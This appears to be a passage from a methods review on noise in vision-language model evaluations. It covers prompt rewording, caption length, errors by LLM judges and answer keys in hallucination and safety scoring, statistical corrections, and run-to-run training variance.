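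The two studies disagree mainly because they used different decoding settings. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about the behaviour of short programs, Wang found that answer-sampling noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and item-sampling noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Greedy decoding continues this shift towards item-sampling noise, as in Miller's example. The SEs in the table above are also for single models, so they include variation in item difficulty that would cancel in a paired comparison. A component study should therefore collect several answers per item if it samples them, as SIUO's protocol requires, but it needs only one if it runs POPE with greedy decoding.

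### The same test in different words

Bhat and colleagues point out that their intervals do not show how far a score would move with a different prompt. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this for hallucination benchmarks in *Measuring the Measurers*. They used 20 checkpoints (saved trained models) from nine open model families, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They ran each test on each checkpoint twice with different seeds, and once more with reworded questions. For yes/no tests, they negated the question to reverse the correct answer, along the lines of "Is there no chair in the image?". For other tests, they used synonymous instructions.

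They then calculated the correlation between the checkpoints' scores in the original test and in each of the other two. For a sample of items, people also checked the models' answers for hallucinations, which gives a correlation between benchmark scores and human judgements:

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Same wording | Reworded | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 0.9634 |
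| AMBER, yes/no part | Yes/no | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 0.9321 |
| AMBER, caption part | Caption | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | Caption | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 0.6818 |
| MMHal-Bench | Free answer | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 0.7518 |
| GAVIE | Free answer | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 0.7938 |

POPE is almost perfectly repeatable and agrees well with human judgements, but its scores are a poor guide to how the same models do on the negated questions. MMHal-Bench is less repeatable, which Yan and colleagues attribute mainly to the language model that grades the answers. Rewording adds no visible noise to MMHal-Bench scores.

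Yan and colleagues attribute POPE's low correlation to the models' bias towards one answer. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, but MiniGPT-4 said yes to 88% of them with a Llama 2 backbone and to only 20% with Vicuna-7B. Both versions had an accuracy of 54.8%. If every other reply counts as "no", the Llama 2 version has an F1 of about 67% and the Vicuna version about 36%, so the backbone appears to matter when models are scored by F1 but not by accuracy. An earlier comparison, *LVLM-eHub* (2023), also blamed a tendency to answer yes for most instruction-tuned models' poor results on such questions.

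Negating the questions in AMBER's yes/no part reversed the order of the two MiniGPT-4 versions. The Vicuna version led the Llama 2 version by 62.2% to 46.1% on the original questions, but Llama 2 led by 53.8% to 39.8% on the negated ones. A study that used only one wording would have reported a backbone effect of either 16 points in Vicuna's favour or 14 points in Llama 2's, depending on the wording.

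But negation is a more drastic change than most rewordings. A model may be bad at negated questions, and "no" in reply to "Is there no chair?" can mean that there is no chair. Qwen-VL-7B answered yes to only 2% of the negated POPE questions, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 50%, though it may have detected the objects just as well as before. The correlation of 0.36 therefore probably exaggerates how much an ordinary paraphrase would change POPE scores. It does show that a POPE score depends on a model's tendency to answer yes or no as well as on its perception, and a new backbone can change this tendency without changing what the encoder detects.

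### High correlations and small component effects

A correlation of 0.9 or more between two tests sounds reassuring, but it depends on how different the models are. If each observed score is a true score plus independent noise, the correlation between two repetitions is

r = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

The noise therefore has an SD of √(1 − r) times the SD of the observed scores. Suppose the 20 checkpoints have scores with an SD of 12 points. A correlation of 0.9996 implies a noise SD of only 0.24 points, but a correlation of 0.98 implies 1.7 points. The difference between two such scores would then have a noise SD of 1.7 × √2 = 2.4 points, more than many component changes would produce. If the same test were given to models in a factorial study whose true scores have an SD of 2 points, the correlation would fall to 0.58, because the models would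 be more alike but the noise would be the same.

On GAVIE, whose repeat correlation is 0.91, the measured advantage of a larger backbone more than doubled between two runs with the same questions and the same trained models. LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter backbone came first in both runs. In one run it scored 5.72 and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 5.55, a gap of 0.17. In the other it scored 5.89 and the smaller version was not among the top five, so the smaller version scored at most 5.45, a gap of at least 0.44.

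### Prompt wording in safety classification

Wording also matters when vision-language models classify inputs as safe or unsafe. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven open models on two benchmarks with 2,037 and 4,031 inputs. Each model had to begin its reply with U for unsafe or S for safe. The researchers read the probability of U directly, so the scores had no noise from sampling answers. They repeated this with 15 prompts that asked for the same decision in different words.

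For a typical input, the probability of U had an SD of 0.16 to 0.30 across the prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. Differences in the permitted reply format explain little of this, since 87% of the variance was between prompts with the same format rules. The models were most often wrong on the inputs whose scores varied most. Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate on UnsafeBench was 17% for the most stable tenth of inputs and 46% for the least stable tenth.

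Weng and colleagues report that Gemma-3-12B's AUROC on UnsafeBench ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 depending on the prompt. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random unsafe input a higher score than a random safe one, and guessing gives 0.5. Adding items to a benchmark does not remove this noise, because every item shares the same prompt. The shifts would nearly cancel over 2,000 inputs if a new prompt moved each input's score independently, but they do not.

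Averaging a model's probabilities over several prompts improves some measures of performance. Weng and colleagues scored the probabilities with a measure that penalises confident mistakes, and the average of 15 prompts beat the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging three prompts gave 60% of the improvement over a typical single prompt that averaging all 15 gave. AUROC improved less consistently, with the average beating the median prompt in only 9 of the 14 combinations. These results are for classification, and a model's willingness to comply with a dangerous request may be more or less sensitive to wording.

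In a component study, all cells should receive the same prompts. A prompt that raises every model's score equally then cancels out of the comparison, as item difficulty does. But a prompt can also favour one backbone over another, as the negated questions did with MiniGPT-4, and a study with a single prompt can't distinguish this from the backbone's effect. With several prompts, researchers can calculate the component effect for each and see how much it varies.

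### Caption length

The wording of a captioning instruction affects hallucination scores largely by changing the caption's length. *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that instructions that produce longer descriptions also produce more hallucinated objects. All models tested in *Hal-Eval* (2024) likewise hallucinated more in long responses.

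Even a trivial change can have a large effect on length. Yan and colleagues replaced "Describe the image." with "Provide a description of the image." in AMBER's caption part, which uses CHAIR_i:

| Model | Words, original | Words, reworded | CHAIR, original | CHAIR, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, Flan-T5-XXL backbone | 105 | 10 | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B backbone | 81 | 11 | 8.5% | 3.1% |
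| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 56 | 23 | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| Otter | 47 | 63 | 10.2% | 12.8% |

The two InstructBLIP backbones differed by 6.6 points with the original instruction and by 0.6 points with the reworded one, which made both models write about ten words. Otter wrote longer captions with the reworded instruction and fell from second best of the four models to worst.

Caption length can also make the two versions of CHAIR rank models differently. In Li and colleagues' results, LLaVA has a lower CHAIR_i than mPLUG-Owl (10.5% against 14.8%) but a higher CHAIR_s (32.7% against 25.4%), and LLaVA's captions are nearly twice as long.

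Wei and colleagues propose comparing models at equal caption length. Their method, LeHaCE, prompts each model with several instructions to get captions of different lengths, fits a curve of hallucination against length, and compares the curves at one chosen length. They also report each curve's slope, which measures how quickly hallucination increases as captions get longer.

Whether a component study should adjust for caption length depends on its claim. If a new backbone writes longer captions with more false objects, users will see those objects, and an adjusted score hides a real effect of the backbone. A claim that a new encoder recognises objects better needs the adjustment, because otherwise a change in caption length can look like a change in object recognition. A study can report both scores if the models' caption lengths overlap. If one model never writes fewer than 80 words and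 the other never more than 20, a comparison at 50 words depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curves.

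## How much error does the scoring add?

Scoring answers with a judge or an answer key can introduce error in three ways. A judge can give the same answer different labels on different occasions. It can also be consistently wrong, for example by labelling every answer that contains a disclaimer as safe. Finally, the answer key can be wrong, in which case even flawless word matching produces a wrong score.

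Researchers can detect whether a scorer contradicts itself by having it score the same answers again. The *HallusionBench* paper (2023) reports that GPT-4's verdicts varied even at temperature 0, so it averages three rounds of scoring. Such inconsistency probably explains much of MMHal-Bench's lower repeatability.

A judge that is consistent on one test may be less consistent on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how often 16 text judges change their preference when the order of the two answers is swapped. Most changed their preference more often on JudgeBench than on the easier MT-Bench, and three did so at least 2.4 times as often. Two recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed theirs less often on JudgeBench.

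### From the true rate to the observed rate

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is unsafe. The judge's sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags an unsafe answer, and its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a safe one. The judge correctly flags p × Se of all answers. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the safe ones, which adds (1 − p)(1 − Sp). Therefore

observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

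If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the first term cancels when we subtract one rate from the other:

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often.

For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% has a J of 0.8. If 30% of model A's answers and 25% of model B's are unsafe, the judge will flag 29% and 25% on average. Both scores are close to the true rates, but the difference between them shrinks from 5 points to 4. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge overstates rates below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and understates rates above it. Here that point is 25%, so model B's average score is exactly right.

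Detecting a smaller difference takes more items, roughly 1/J² times as many if the models answer different sets of questions. In the example, 80% power requires about 1,930 items per model instead of 1,250. The relative increase is larger in a paired comparison, where both models answer the same questions, because item difficulty cancels but the judge's errors on the two models' answers may not. If the models truly differ on 15% of items and the judge's errors are independent, the number rises from about 460 to 1,140.

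### When the judge is less accurate for one model

Scoring errors make a real effect harder to find when they are equal across backbones, and can create an effect where there is none when they are unequal. Suppose 30% of answers are unsafe with either backbone. Backbone Y writes longer and more detailed refusals, and the judge mistakes slightly more of them for compliance, so its false-positive rate (1 − Sp) is 3 points higher for Y. This affects only the 70% of answers that are safe, so Y's observed unsafe rate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points higher. A study would report that backbone Y makes the model less safe, although the true unsafe rate is the same. A 3-point difference in sensitivity would shift the score by only 0.9 points, because it affects only the 30% of answers that are unsafe.

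Adding items makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the 2.1-point false effect. With 1,000 items per model, the unpaired difference has an SE of about 2 points, so the false effect is not significant. With 10,000 items, the SE is about 0.65 points, and the false effect is more than three SEs from zero. More training runs don't help either, because every run with backbone Y produces answers in much the same style.

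A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two models and still distort the comparison between them. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), two models each comply with exactly half of the harmful requests, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the observed compliance rates are 46% and 60% on average. These numbers imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% for the first model, against 90% and 30% for the second. The paper also cites a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mislabeled one distinctive kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake that was rare with other models.

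### How accurate are safety judges?

The largest recent audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), compares safety judges with 6,642 human labels. (Its introduction gives 6,442, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 labels add up to 6,642.) Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B answered 100 text-only requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, in several adversarial conditions. An automatic judge first screened the answers, and people then labelled only those it flagged, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Answers at 3 or above counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 labels from outside annotators and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

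By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The percentages are swapped in the text, but its statement that the number of answers falls as the score rises fits the counts.) Four other judges then labelled 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, with an average accuracy of about 57%, where guessing would give 50%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so on such answers it would be only 0.14, and a true difference of 5 points would appear as 0.7 points.

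The judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. One judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and on 58% of Gemma-27B's. On average, smaller models' answers were somewhat harder to judge. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful did not solve the problem, and neither did combining the judges, which were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

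The audit corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, the condition with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

These accuracies probably understate how accurate the scoring would be in a component study with ordinary requests. One judge had already flagged every answer in the audit, so the sample lacks the plain refusals that are easiest to label. Because it excludes unflagged answers, the audit also can't estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses, and multiplying by precision corrects only for false alarms. The differences between models are a bigger concern, because a component study compares models.

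*MSTS* (2025) compares eight automatic judges with human labels for 4,000 answers to its English prompts, which are dangerous only in combination with an image. The best judge overall, Gemini-1.5, had a precision of 53% for unsafe answers. GPT-4o found 91% of the unsafe answers, but its precision was only 19%. Llama-3.2-90B found only 20%, with a precision of 57%. Dividing the share found by the precision shows that GPT-4o flagged almost five times as many answers as people did and Llama-3.2-90B about a third as many, so the two judges would give the same answers unsafe rates that differ by a factor of nearly 14.

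Newer judges do better when they receive a description of the correct response. *EviSafe* (2026) gives its GPT-5.4 judge a reference annotation but not the image. In a blinded audit of 200 records, the judge agreed with people on 92.5% of the main safety decisions. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) translated most of the *MSTS* prompts and also found that reference answers improved agreement with people. Its judges still missed many unsafe answers.

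People don't agree perfectly on these labels either. Noe and colleagues had two people rate each of 400 answers on a five-point scale. The raters' weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.81 for text-only prompts and 0.68 for prompts with images. Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they define a safe answer. *MSTS* counts every refusal as safe, while Noe and colleagues' raters marked a refusal as a mild violation if it failed to discourage a harmful plan. A backbone that refuses tersely would therefore do better under the *MSTS* rule.

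### Changing the judge

Changing the judge can reverse the order of two models even when their answers stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model fixed (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and wrote 12 versions of its instructions with the same definition of harm. Under each version, the judge labelled six language models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. The share of answers labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1.

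The differences between models therefore changed too. DeepSeek V3's rate was 10 points above GPT-4.1's with one version of the instructions and 32 points above it with another. GLM-5 was up to 7.2 points worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with some versions and up to 1.8 points better with others, so which model looked safer depended on the wording. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate in all 12 cases. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't be used to tell which version is the most accurate. Most of the variation came from judgements about copyright, which changed by up to 39.6 points, while no other category changed by more than 5.4.

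Replacing the judge model can have a similar effect. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for multimodal safety tests, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges of the same 190 answers, with identical instructions. Their labels matched 83.7% of the time, but GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of the answers as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o applied that label and GPT-5.2 did not, so averaging over more answers would not have brought the two rates together.

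In *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025), which presents a meme-based safety benchmark, four OpenAI models were used as judges, and their agreement with a human annotator ranged from 62% to 97%. The newer gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest agreement, mainly because it often labelled refusals such as "Sorry" as completed tasks. The older gpt-4o-mini reached 93%. With gpt-4.1-mini as the judge, a backbone that makes a model refuse more often could raise that model's measured rate of harmful completions.

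*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how models recognise and respond to physical risks, shows that changing the judge need not affect scores much. It rescored five models with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.7-Flash in place of GPT-5, keeping the reference answers and detailed criteria fixed. No score moved by more than 1.5 points. Only three models changed places, and their original scores were within 1.9 points of one another. But one of them, EmbodiSafety-4B, led Gemini-3.8-Flash by 0.7 points when GPT-5 was the judge and trailed it by 1.6 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash was. The differences that a component study reports may be no larger than these.

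A study should use one judge version and one set of instructions for every cell. If a company withdraws the judge halfway through, the researchers need to rescore all the stored answers with its replacement. Otherwise, if the early and late cells differ in a component, that component's measured effect will include the effect of changing the judge.

### Language models that grade hallucination

Hallucination is easier to judge when the correct answer is short and factual. *HALP* (2026) finds 97% agreement between a GPT-4 judge and the consensus of three experts on 200 answers from vision-language models. *HallusionBench* reports a negligible difference between GPT-4 and human grading of answers from GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5.

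MMHal-Bench requires longer answers, and its original judge is a text-only GPT-4 that receives a list of objects and a reference answer instead of the picture. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that its researchers disagreed with about 20% of the grades they checked. The judge had passed some answers with hallucinations and failed some correct ones, apparently because the text did not mention everything in the picture. The researchers checked only cases that their models commonly won or lost, not a random sample, so the error rate for the whole benchmark may differ. This fault could lower scores most for models with better encoders, since they may describe small objects that are in the picture but missing from the judge's list. The researchers switched to GPT-4o, which also receives the image.

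The judge's version also affects scores. *MMBench-Video* (2024) finds that GPT-3.5 judges gave higher scores than GPT-4 judges on a video question-answering benchmark. The GPT-3.5 scores were also further from human ratings on 100 questions and varied more between versions.

### Errors in POPE's answer key

POPE needs no language model as a judge, but its answer key comes from COCO's object labels, some of which are wrong. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked the key for all 500 photographs. Two people agreed on a label for each question: "yes" if the object was visible, "no" if it wasn't, or "ambiguous" if COCO's own labels were inconsistent, such as on whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

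| Questions | Key was wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Key says "yes" (the same in all three sets) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Key says "no", random objects | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Key says "no", frequent objects | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Key says "no", adversarial objects | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Typical errors were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and a person in the background whom the original annotators had missed. The three sets share the same 1,500 questions about present objects, as their identical recall suggested, so pooling the sets repeats the errors in those questions.

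Across the three sets, the key was wrong on about 5.5% of questions. If these errors had nothing to do with the models' replies, they would shrink differences in accuracy by a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.055, or 0.89, and do little harm. But most of them are objects that the key wrongly lists as present, so the key rewards models that say "yes" readily. Neuhaus and Hein reversed the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models again. These are seven of them, with F1 averaged over the three sets:

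| Model | "Yes" replies on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Llama backbone | 52.2% | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral backbone | 49.7% | 89.3% (8) | 91.1% (13) |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna backbone | 49.0% | 88.8% (10) | 91.1% (11) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
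| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

Comparing the three versions of LLaVA-NeXT is close to a backbone comparison. On the set with random absent objects, Llama scores highest with the original key (92.6%), followed by Mistral (92.0%) and Vicuna (91.6%). The corrected key reverses the order, with Vicuna at 93.6%, Mistral at 93.3% and Llama at 92.5%. The photographs and replies are the same in both cases, so this reversal comes entirely from the key, though differences this small could also change with other photographs. The Llama version answers "yes" more often than the other two, which raises its score with the original key and lowers it with the corrected one.

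RePOPE's labels reflect the judgement of two people, and other annotators might define "ambiguous" differently. But rescoring stored POPE replies with both the original and the RePOPE labels takes almost no effort, and a component effect that changes sign between the two is not good evidence about hallucination.

### Correcting scores with human labels

If researchers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

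corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

To estimate Se and Sp, people label a subset of the answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. These estimates have errors of their own, which Lee and colleagues include in the SE. If r is the observed rate on n answers, p is the corrected rate, and people found m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe answers in the subset, then

SE = √(r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁)/(Se + Sp − 1)

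In the example with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, model A's observed rate of 29% on 1,000 answers has an SE of 1.4 points. With 100 unsafe and 100 safe answers in the labelled subset, the corrected rate of 30% has an SE of 2.9 points. Even if the judge scored unlimited answers, the SE would fall only to 2.3 points unless people labelled more answers.

So it may be better to drop the judge and average the human labels. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach at least about 85% on both before this correction can give a smaller standard error than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough.

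Estimating Se and Sp once and applying them to every model would save labelling, but it would make the earlier false effect worse. If the judge's false-positive rate is 3 points higher for backbone Y and the correction assumes equal rates, dividing by J = 0.8 increases the false difference from 2.1 points to 2.6.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger distortions with real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered text questions in maths and biology for which the correct answers were known. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in accuracy when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals:

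| Method | Maths, in points | Biology, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| One correction for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate corrections, same formula | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Separate corrections, PPI++ | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

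In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and the shared correction gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign. In maths, the difference in J between the models was not significant, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead when the models were almost equal.

PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the human labels instead of from the judge's:

estimate = human rate on the subset + λ × (judge's rate on all other answers − judge's rate on the subset)

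PPI++ sets the weight λ to minimize the variance. If the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. With the judge from the earlier example, 200 randomly chosen human labels and a very large number of judged answers, the SE for one model would be 1.9 points, compared with 3.2 from the human labels alone. The difference between two models with 200 labels each would have an SE of 2.7 points and an MDE of about 7.6. In the biology comparison, PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but roughly tripled its size.

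In a component study, the labelled subset must therefore include answers from every encoder, projector and backbone. If the researchers also claim an interaction, they need labels from every combination tested, because the judge's errors may differ between combinations. They should draw the answers at random from both those the judge passed and those it flagged, spread them over the training runs, and hide from the annotators which model wrote them. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J with its interval.

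A small audit can't establish that the errors are equal. Suppose people label 100 safe answers from each of two backbones, and the judge's false-positive rate is about 5%. The difference between the two false-positive rates has an SE of 3.1 points, which is too large to reliably detect the 3-point gap that produced the false effect. Detecting a gap between 5% and 8% with 80% power would take about 1,050 safe answers from each backbone. With fewer labels, the study should keep the separate corrections and accept their wider intervals, even if the judge's measured error rates are similar.

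## How much does the score change when the same model is trained again?

The noise discussed so far arises after training, but training the same cell again also changes its score. For LLaVA-1.5 and similar open models, the run-to-run SD (s) is about 0.3 points on a POPE set and 0.6 to 4 points on tests with fewer than 250 items. Reusing the random seed does not remove this variation. Published estimates of s are few and imprecise, and almost none are for safety scores.

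### What the seed controls

The seed sets the projector's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The order matters because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous step. Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and the seed determines which parts. If developers train the backbone with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the seed also sets initial values in those matrices.

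Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, froze LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained only an added image branch with about 3% as many parameters as the model. They trained two versions of the branch with three seeds each. Because of a configuration mistake, the seed changed the initial weights and the dropout but not the order of the 665,000 examples. The two versions' POPE scores have SDs of 0.11 and 0.19 points across seeds, which they call a lower bound.

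*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has the opposite problem, because its SDs combine the effect of retraining with the effects of changing the training examples and test items. It fine-tuned five open vision-language models to read bank cheques, again with three seeds, but each seed also drew a new split of the 3,748 images into training and test sets. The "seed variance" that Bhat and colleagues report involves no retraining. Researchers therefore need to check what changed between runs before they reuse a published SD.

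### Five runs of five models

The most direct evidence comes from SR, who trained LLaVA-1.5-7B five times through both stages. SR also trained InternVL2.5, an open model family with the same three components, at four sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters. These runs repeated only the second stage, because the full data for the first are not public. Each set of five runs used different seeds, and SR then trained five more with one fixed seed. The paper calls its results "variance" but defines them as standard deviations. The table gives those SDs in points, with the range over the four sizes for InternVL2.5:

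| Benchmark | Items | LLaVA-1.5, different seeds | LLaVA-1.5, same seed | InternVL2.5, different seeds | InternVL2.5, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, random objects (F1) | 2,910 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.15–0.47 | 0.24–0.62 |
| POPE, frequent objects (F1) | 3,000 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18–0.33 | 0.16–0.55 |
| POPE, adversarial objects (F1) | 3,000 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.15–0.43 | 0.25–0.48 |
| SEED-Bench | 14,233 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.24–0.33 | 0.18–0.26 |
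| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.51–1.44 | 0.64–1.88 |
| MM-Vet | 217 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.63–3.09 | 1.06–1.65 |
| V*, object attributes | 115 | 2.25 | 0.70 | – | – |
| V*, object positions | 76 | 4.22 | 0.75 | – | – |

POPE is the only hallucination test among them. Its SDs across seeds range from 0.15 to 0.47 points, and averaging the variances over all five models and three sets gives an s of 0.29. If the true SD is 0.29, two runs of the same cell will differ by more than 0.8 points one time in twenty.

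This is less than half of the 0.63 points that item sampling contributes to a single POPE score. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a text model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found that variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark. A study therefore can't assume that a source of noise is negligible because it was small for another model.

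The large SDs come from small tests. One question in the position part of V*, a test of fine detail in large images, is worth 1.3 points, so an SD of 4.22 is about three questions. LLaVA-1.5 also scores only 54% there, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a model near that level can easily change its answers when retrained. On MM-Vet, a GPT model grades the answers, so s also includes inconsistency in the grading.

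Larger models were not reliably more stable. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 had higher SDs than the 7-billion-parameter version on several benchmarks, including SEED-Bench and MM-Vet. SR also extended the second stage to three passes through the data. The SDs fell steadily on four benchmarks that SR says the training data covered, but they moved up and down on MM-Vet, one part of V* and POPE's adversarial set. SR attributes this to small tests and POPE's wrong labels. A simpler explanation is that an SD estimated from five runs is itself noisy.

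### Why the same seed gives a different model

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each result is rounded down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor divides long sums among many threads, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on which threads finish first. The number format bf16, which is common in training, keeps fewer than three significant digits.

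Liu and Wu saw the effect of rounding in layers they never trained. These layers had identical weights before and after training, yet their output vectors differed by up to 0.0002 in cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The difference stays about that small in a frozen layer, but during training it changes the next weight update and therefore every later one.

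Software can add to the variation between training runs by choosing a different algorithm for the same calculation. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) seeds all four random-number generators in its code. But it leaves on a setting that times several algorithms and uses the fastest, so it does not guarantee that a run can be reproduced exactly.

In SR's same-seed runs, the POPE SDs range from 0.16 to 0.62 points, and averaging their variances gives a pooled SD of 0.37. With different seeds, the SD is 0.29. The true SD can't be lower with different seeds, because those runs have the same rounding differences plus the seed's effect, but the gap is small enough to be chance. The results suggest that most of the run-to-run variation on POPE remains when the seed is fixed. Other tests may differ. LLaVA-1.5's SD was lower with a fixed seed on 10 of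 its 15 tests, and on V* positions it fell from 4.22 to 0.75.

Giving every cell seed 42 does not remove run-to-run noise from the comparison. Researchers could force the hardware to add numbers in a fixed order, which usually slows training, and the same cell would then give the same score each time. But that score would still be a single sample, and seed 43 would give a different one. A claim that one encoder is better than another should not depend on the choice of seed.

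### Errors in the published figures

SR's numbers do not all fit together:

- InternVL2.5-8B scores 55.68% on the chart-reading test ChartQA in the table for different seeds and 79.71% in the table for one seed, with SDs below 1 in both. The 4-billion-parameter version scores about 79% in both tables, so 55.68 is probably a typing error.
- The text reports jumps of up to 5% on DocVQA, a test with scanned documents, from non-determinism alone. The largest same-seed SD on that test is 0.46 points, and five scores with that SD can't lie more than about 1.5 points apart.
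- LLaVA-1.5's mean F1 on POPE's random set is 87.14 with different seeds and 84.55 with one seed. The gap of 2.6 points is more than seven times either SD, so something besides the seed probably changed between the two sets of runs.
- A third table, which compares answer formats, gives LLaVA-1.5 POPE SDs of 0.49 to 0.90 points instead of 0.20 to 0.37.
- The same-seed mean of 59.86% on V* positions is impossible for five runs on 76 questions. They would have 227 or 228 correct answers in total, which gives 59.74% or 60.00%. A mean over four runs would fit.

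The InternVL2.5 means are more reassuring, since the two tables agree to within half a point on every POPE set. LLaVA-1.5's lower SDs with a fixed seed are less trustworthy, because the two sets of runs may not have used the same set-up. SR's figures are good enough to show that s on POPE is a few tenths of a point, but not whether it is 0.2 or 0.5 for a particular model.

### How precisely do five runs measure the spread?

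Even without such errors, five scores say little about their own spread. If scores from n runs are normally distributed with a true SD of σ, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 5, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.484 to 11.14. Solving for σ gives

s × √(4/11.14) < σ < s × √(4/0.484)

or from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. More runs narrow the interval slowly:

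| Training runs | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

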